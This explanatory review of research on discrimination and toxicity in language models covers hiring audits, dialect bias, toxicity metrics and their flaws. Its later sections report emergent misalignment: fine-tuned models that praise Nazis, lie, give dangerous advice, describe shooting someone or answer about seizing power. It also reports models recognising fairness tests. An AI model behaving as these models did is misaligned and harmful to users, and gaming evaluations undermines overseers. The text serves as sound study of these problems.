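In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies comparing reactions to sex discrimination in hiring by a person and by an algorithm. Participants included people recruited online, a roughly representative sample and a group of technology workers. Participants were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated, mainly because they were less likely to think it had a prejudiced motive. In the last study, they were also less likely to hold the company legally liable for the algorithm's discrimination.

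The participants had a point about the algorithm, since a résumé screener doesn't dislike women. But that doesn't show whether the people who built or bought it meant to discriminate. An employer might choose a screener because it rejects women, and the public might then be more forgiving than if a manager had rejected the same applicants by hand. Masking could thus protect an employer's reputation as well as its legal position.

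The same researchers also found that people gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. People seem to think that results, good or bad, reveal less about a company's character when software produced them.

People don't always judge machines leniently, however. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of randomised experiments in which Americans judged the same action, attributed to either a person or a machine. It concludes that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. An honest mistake therefore excuses a person more than it excuses a machine.

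This fits the results on hiring. When a manager rejects qualified women, people readily infer prejudice and blame the manager for the motive as well as the result. When an algorithm does the same, they blame it only for the result. After an obvious accident, such as a failed flood warning, people may blame a machine more than a human forecaster, because only the human can plead good intentions.

People may also fail to notice that discrimination has occurred. *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people were less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as biased if an algorithm had produced it. Participants believed that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone. That is often true, but identical rules can still disadvantage a group, as the postcode example shows.

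All three teams gathered their evidence before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their results may not apply to toxic output, because a chatbot that writes insults in the first person may seem to have motives more than a résumé screener does. The results also come largely from people's reactions to short descriptions, and someone who has lost a job or a loan might be less forgiving.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found the same tendency among members of stigmatised groups, who are the most likely to be harmed. The tendency also made people less willing to act against a possibly discriminatory result. If rejected applicants assume that the software was fair, they are less likely to complain or contact a journalist, so the incident is less likely to enter a database.

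## Experiments that test models for discrimination

Researchers can rarely tell from a real case how the same applicant would have fared as a member of another group, but they can test this directly with an experiment. In a paired test, a researcher submits two applications that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as the name, and compares the decisions. If one group does better over many pairs, the cue must be responsible.

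### From employers to models

These experiments adapt a method from field studies of human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés with randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. A better résumé also raised the callback rate more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

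For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the gap varied a lot between companies, so an average near zero can hide discrimination against women at some companies and against men at others.

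Models are easier to test than employers. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names might notice, but a model that handles each request separately keeps no record of the first version. Researchers can also submit tens of thousands of pairs of résumés cheaply. But these tests usually cover a single step, such as deciding whom to call, with no real vacancy and no recruiter who could overrule the model.

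### A racial gap that changed direction

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the field studies to 14 language models. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

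The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It treated both candidates alike in the other 22,628.

Gap: (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the pairs in which both candidates got the same answer. If neither group had an advantage, the remaining 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, with roughly 698 on each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one, and subtracts 1 to correct for the counts being whole numbers.

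McNemar's statistic: (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6

If there were no real advantage, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 10.8 only once in a thousand tests, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 185.6. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not quite true because four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis using each advertisement, rather than each pair, as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

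The table gives their results for eight of the models, with McNemar's statistic worked out from their counts. A positive gap favours white names.

| Model | Released | "Yes" rate | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap (points) | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 185.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 3.0 |
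| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104.3 |

Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of tests. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with complete data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

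A high statistic does not mean that a gap is large. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among applicants to the same employer, but this comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because it accepted 91% of candidates. It accepted about 92% of those with white names and 90% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers called back roughly 10% of applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names, a ratio of about 0.67. When a tool accepts nearly everyone, a gap matters mainly to the few it rejects, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

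GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates in a pair different answers 1,775 times, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences almost cancelled out. Particular names may have helped or hurt candidates regardless of race. Some of the differences may also be noise, because a model can answer the same request differently even at settings meant to prevent this. Submitting some applications twice under the same name would have shown how much of the difference was noise.

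Gao and colleagues hypothesise that developers' later training first pushed models past equal treatment and then, as methods improved, back towards it. They did not compare any model before and after this training. Only one of the 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, predates 2024, so the pattern attributed to the "older generation" may be peculiar to that model. The return to neutrality is also uncertain, since GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had one of the largest gaps in favour of Black names.

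### A large study that found no gap

A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reliable sign of discrimination.

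The researchers used 12 applications in each field and put 40 names on each one. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of the three fields, three formats and four groups of applicants (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). With 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would give a false alarm even if no model discriminated, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. None of the comparisons met it.

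The closest result to an effect was a small advantage for Black names in the hiring and lending ratings, just under 0.05 points on the five-point scale. The racial gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, and the data made an average gap of more than about half a percentage point unlikely in either direction. The rankings gave less precise estimates. After collecting more data, the researchers could rule out a hiring penalty as large as the penalty in the charity study, but they could not rule out one that large in lending or triage.

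When four applications differed only in names associated with different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often. The models may therefore have given equal ranks because the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed ties, rather than to hide their preferences.

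Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their test by ranking applications of different quality and rotating the names among them. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. But when asked to choose from several answers that included "a test of fairness", they chose it for 70% of the disguised tests and for 74% of similar requests that involved no comparison between groups. Estimates of how often models detect a test can therefore differ greatly depending on how researchers ask.

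The order of the list mattered at least as much as race or gender in the disguised rankings. Being listed first helped an applicant by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the difference could be due to chance. A researcher who always listed the white applicant first could easily mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. They then found that their schedule had assigned more of the Black names to weaker applications. When both groups had the same applications, as a paired test requires, the gap fell to 0.01 points.

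### Why the two studies can disagree

The studies mostly tested different models, but this doesn't fully explain why their results differ, because both tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that the model favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found that its hiring ratings slightly favoured Black names, but the difference could be due to chance.

A more likely reason is that a name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the candidate is close to the cut-off. Suppose a model scores candidates out of 100, accepts those with at least 60, and adds one point for a Black name. The name would change the outcome for a candidate scoring 59.5, but not for one scoring 40 or 80. Gao and colleagues had thousands of combinations of candidate and job, so some were bound to be close to the cut-off. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 applications per field, and perhaps none of their hiring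 applications was close to the cut-off for most of the models.

The studies also differed in how small a gap they could detect. Gao and colleagues tested each model separately with 24,024 pairs, enough to detect gaps well under one point. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly combined the results of their five models, so a gap in one model might not show in the average. They also reported that earlier paired tests, with other models, names and questions, had found bias in both directions. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published result for a different model or task, and would need to test its own tool with its own instructions and applicants.

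### Realistic instructions and unstated reasons

Small changes to the instructions can bring back a bias that seemed to have gone. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran simple hiring tests in which they told models not to discriminate, and found racial gaps close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the instruction not to discriminate was still there. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

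It was hard to predict which prompts would produce racial gaps. Given a description of Meta, three leading commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

One obvious possible cause of the gaps was the language about diversity on Meta's careers page. A model might interpret "people from all backgrounds" as a hint to prefer minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted all such phrases, and the gaps remained about the same size, so the phrases were probably not the main cause. Researchers can use paired tests in this way to eliminate one explanation at a time.

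The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks only whether a tool's explanations sound fair would miss this kind of discrimination. The omission does not show that the model was hiding the bias, because a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable.

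The researchers reduced the bias by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations.

- They compared the average activations for text about Black and white people, and the difference gave them a "race direction".
- They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If the averages were 2 and 4, the midpoint would be 3.
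- While the model processed a résumé, they set its position along the race direction to the midpoint and left everything else unchanged. They did the same for gender.

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in the four models with public weights that were tested, and lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also worked when the only cue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. This suggests that the gaps depended on how the models represented race, not on irrelevant features of the names. It does not show how that representation came to affect hiring decisions.

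In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added mistakes typical of people learning English to standard bias tests, and five models generally relied more on stereotypes as a result. In one test, a model had to work out which of two workers a pronoun referred to. Qwen2.5-32B was 6.7 points more accurate when the answer fitted a gender stereotype than when it did not, and this difference rose to 12.2 points when about 30% of the words contained mistakes. Tests in fluent English may therefore understate the bias that many users encounter.

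Most paired tests also begin with a blank conversation. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six models a memory of past conversations and had simulated users slip prejudiced remarks into ordinary questions. Bias in the models' later decisions grew over 100 exchanges and spread to unrelated subjects. In such a case, the prejudice comes from a user, who may never have asked the model to discriminate.

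### Names and the words around them

Real résumés reveal identity through more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, while the names, titles, pronouns, group affiliations and some descriptive phrases varied. One candidate appeared both as "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", described as an understanding professional and people manager, and as "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", described as a technical professional and technical lead.

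Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with fairness training. When the researchers told them to consider the whole profile, all five gave the male versions salaries that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average in both roles. Differences by race varied much more between models.

Keita and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini estimated lower salaries for women, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the same model accepted women more often than men. The results differ partly because Keita and colleagues asked about pay rather than interviews, but the descriptive phrases in the résumés also mattered. To separate the effect of the phrases from that of the names, they combined each type of name with each type of wording in 300 résumés. The table shows how much each raised the salary estimate in the recruiter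 role, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Wording typical of men | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounted for the whole gap, so its results in the two studies are compatible. In the expert role, the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect only in Llama.

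Whether the effect of wording is discrimination depends on what the words mean. "Technical lead" may describe a better-paid job than "people manager", in which case a higher estimate is reasonable. But if recruiters and referees describe equally qualified men and women differently, the wording acts as a proxy for gender.

### Models that pass the obvious tests

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 avoided openly prejudiced answers but still made stereotyped associations. On standard test questions that lacked enough information to answer, such as which of two people had committed a crime, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations. They told eight models to assign each word in a list to one of two groups.

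In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were in the humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences. The bias score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 in an example about race, where it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

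The result for race is less alarming than it first appears. "Black" and "white" are also colours with a long history of figurative meanings, as in "a black mood", and a model could link "black" with "tragic" without any reference to people. The association was weaker when the researchers used African names instead. Forcing a choice also exaggerates small preferences. Someone who leans towards one answer by 51% to 49% will seem to have a firm view if they pick that answer every time.

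Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then asked it which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. Such decisions are closer to real discrimination than word association is, but the test still forced the model to give the two candidates different jobs. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and found no such pattern in newer models.

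### Dialect instead of names

The strongest evidence that hidden bias persists in models comes from tests of dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the speaker was like. One pair of statements began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

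The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions.

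Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results. They tested this with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors.

The models in that study are now old, but newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They all rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. But when the same self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard English, every model rated the writer as less hireable, by an average of 31 points.

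The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Törnberg used only 15 introductions for the dialect test and filled them with features of the dialect, which is a much stronger cue than a name. Some people who speak the dialect would also switch to standard English in a job application. But the results point in opposite directions. An employer who tested a model only with names could conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants, even though it heavily penalised those who wrote as many Black Americans speak.

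The bias may be worse when a model compares people directly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them rate about 2,000 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent and more aggressive. The gap widened when they saw both versions together, and widened further when the dialects were labelled. This last result conflicts with the idea that models hide their bias once a group is mentioned, though naming a dialect differs from naming a race. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias on some traits but did not work consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

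### What a gap says about its cause

A well-designed paired test establishes that a cue changed the decision, but not why. A 2.12-point gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's, in either direction, could have at least three causes, and telling them apart requires further tests.

| Possible cause | How it produces a gap | A test that could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns from text or records in which one group does better | Train similar models on altered data and compare them |
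| Mitigation that overshot | The developer trains the model not to disadvantage a group and ends up favouring it | Test the same model before and after fine-tuning |
| An instruction | A deployer tells the model to prefer a group, or uses wording that has this effect | Repeat the test without the instruction |

Researchers who write the model's instructions themselves, as Gao and colleagues did, can rule out a secret instruction from an employer to discriminate. But an outsider who tests an employer's finished hiring tool usually cannot see its system prompt, so they could not rule this out if they got the same result.

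Overcorrection could plausibly explain why the newer models favour Black names. Törnberg argues that name-based hiring bias is easy to spot, so developers may have trained against it too strongly while neglecting dialect bias. Similarly, Google's image generator produced Black Nazi soldiers because of an attempt to show a range of people. But a developer who deliberately favoured Black applicants could produce the same gap.

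Hofmann and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable), the models' open descriptions of African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, but their associations with African American English barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This fits the idea that such training corrects only the bias that developers look for, though the two models may have differed in other ways.

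The dialect bias probably has several sources. Hofmann and colleagues point to prejudice in web text, including parodies of African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters meant to clean up training data remove a disproportionate amount of text in the dialect, and that the models used to score answers during fine-tuning tend to give the dialect lower scores. Both practices can contribute to the bias without anyone intending to treat Black users worse.

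A paired test can also miss discrimination. The hypothetical warehouse screener passes fewer Black applicants because it uses postcodes. If a researcher changed only the names, the screener would treat both applications in each pair the same and appear fair. The researcher would have to vary the postcode, or compare results for real applicants of different races, to find the discrimination.

A test that finds a gap can raise the employer's level of fault. An employer that keeps using the tool unchanged after that is discriminating knowingly, whatever caused the gap.

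## Experiments on where toxic output comes from

A paired test of decisions compares two applicants' results, but abusive text has no such natural comparison. Researchers instead have a model write many times and count how often it produces abuse. They can work out whether the abuse comes from the training text, the instructions or the fine-tuning by changing one of these at a time.

### How researchers measure toxicity

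Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, introduced a test that many later studies have reused. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five language models continue the first half 25 times. A classifier, a separate program that scores text, then gave each continuation a number from 0 to 1. The classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and any text that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The study reported two figures:

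- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

A small invented example, with two prompts and four continuations each, shows how they work.

| | Scores of the four continuations | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60 |
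| Prompt B | 0.05, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.40 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.60 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.50. One of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50%. Yet only one continuation in eight was toxic, and the average score was 0.23. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both describe the worst of several attempts, which is useful for a company with millions of users but exaggerates what a single user is likely to see.

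Both figures also rise with the number of attempts. If each continuation has a 2.7% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic result is about 50% in 25 attempts and 94% in 100. This affects Gehman and colleagues' comparison of remedies. A method called PPLM, which adjusts a model's internal state as it writes, seemed to work best, with a toxicity probability of 17% after harmless prompts. Further training on clean text gave 23%. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers took only 10 continuations per prompt. With 25, its figure would have been between 17% and 37%, so it may not have been the better method.

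The classifier makes mistakes too. When three of the researchers judged 100 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they agreed with Perspective 80% of the time. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that it tends to give high scores to African American English, to slurs that gay and transgender people have reclaimed, and to replies that argue against hate. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Because it reads a short text without context, it cannot distinguish using a slur from quoting it to condemn it. It also misses hatred that avoids obvious words. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97.

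A model that writes fluent African American English may therefore get a worse toxicity score than one that avoids the dialect. Choosing the model with the better score would then mean choosing the one that serves speakers of the dialect less well.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. When researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%, so comparing scores within one study is safer than comparing them between studies. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements.

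### Pretraining text

Language models in 2020 produced abuse even after harmless prompts. When OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, at least one was toxic for 50% of harmless prompts and 87% of toxic ones. Some of the harmless prompts that most reliably led to abuse ended with an opening quotation mark or with words such as "full of".

Gehman and colleagues found offensive material in the web text used to train several of these models. To test whether such text causes toxic output, they trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, either non-toxic or toxic. They also tried blocking a list of offensive words. The table shows the toxicity probability for each version.

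| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| More training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| More training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Original, with offensive words blocked | 27% | 43% | 81% |

The training text clearly matters, since changing it made output much more or much less toxic. Blocking words did little, because a model can write something hateful in polite words. The prompt also matters. *GLaM* (2021) reported that the toxicity of a model's continuations closely followed that of its prompts. But even a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia had a toxicity probability of 44% after harmless prompts.

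Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing abusive text before pretraining can make a model's toxicity harder to correct later. They trained small models on the same clean web text and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried to reduce each model's toxicity, either with an instruction to be respectful or by steering, which means shifting the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 demographic groups.

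| Correction | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic but the corrected model less toxic. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few examples of abuse represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering the model away from abuse also disturbs its handling of those ideas. In their account, more examples make the model's representation of toxicity more distinct. Their evidence is that simple classifiers using the models' activations recognised toxic text better in the model trained with 4chan posts.

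The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data, and strong steering noticeably worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the 4chan posts helped much less, lowering toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the best proportion of 4chan posts for a large model could be very different, or zero. The method also creates a security risk, because anyone who obtained the model's weights could leave out the steering and would have a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean text.

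This experiment also shows why training data alone is poor evidence of a developer's intent. Kilcher used posts from the same board to build a bot that imitated its users, whereas Li and colleagues used them to build a model that was easier to keep from producing toxic output.

### Instructions and personas

A developer or deployer can make a model abusive without retraining it by telling it whom to imitate. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to give 90 personas to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They mostly asked it to say something bad about particular countries, religions, races and professions, and scored the worst of several answers.

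| Persona | Average toxicity score | Chance of answering a request for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

These users asked for abuse, and the persona mainly stopped the model from refusing. But the "bad person" persona also raised toxicity from 0.09 to 0.42 when the model was only asked to continue sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. A user who doesn't know about the system prompt could therefore receive abuse without asking for it.

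A deployer could accidentally cause a smaller version of this. Journalist personas averaged 0.29 and business personas 0.15. Someone who gives a chatbot the voice of a well-known columnist to make it livelier might not expect it to also become ruder about religions.

Later models can still produce abuse in character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the persona of a bitter person who bullies people online. Asked how it would express its frustrations, the model described creating fake accounts to attack strangers. When the researchers steered its activations towards its usual assistant character, it only remarked that successful people can be annoying and that some people respond with negative comments. This example was selected, so it does not show how often the model behaves this way. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects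 in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model to play characters better can also weaken its safeguards in some roles. The developer of a storytelling app could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

### Hatred from flawed computer code

Fine-tuning can make a model hateful even when the training examples contain no hatred. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and the answer did not mention. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to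 many others.

The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The lower figure is the fairer estimate. Both figures include answers about seizing power or deceiving people, so the rate of hateful answers alone was lower.

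Betley and colleagues used two controls to find out what in the data caused this:

- In one, the model trained on secure code in reply to the same requests. It did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem.
- In the other, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests either.

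The second control is more revealing because the two sets of flawed code were identical. Betley and colleagues suggested that secretly giving someone unsafe code implies malice, whereas giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not. If so, a model can learn the apparent intent behind its training examples as well as their content.

Later work suggests that a legitimate context considerably reduces this misalignment but doesn't always remove it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the classroom version with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training examples, as requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In one, the model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025)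 had already found that telling a model trained in this way "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" could bring out some misalignment.

The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models, comparing a version of each trained on flawed code with one trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were reliably worse after training on flawed code. In one test, a model had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on flawed code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

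In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found the effect in all four large models they tested. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions. Higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
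| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Both Qwen models got somewhat worse even after training on secure code. Without this control, a researcher would blame the flawed code for damage that ordinary fine-tuning also causes.

Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect, stopping earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the skill that the training was meant to teach. They therefore call it an avoidable result of training for too long. This helps developers only if they test repeatedly for misalignment during fine-tuning, as well as checking whether the model has learned the task.

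### A "toxic persona" inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect as training on flawed code. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

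They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable pattern in text. Their search had three steps:

- They ran the model on the same questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most.
- They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
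- They weakened the most powerful ones in the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour improved.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Because both changes affected behavior, the feature is probably part of the cause of misalignment and not just a sign of it. Several other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm.

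Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to provide unsafe code without a warning, so imitating villains more strongly helps the model predict the flawed answers. It also makes the model show villains' other traits, such as contempt for people.

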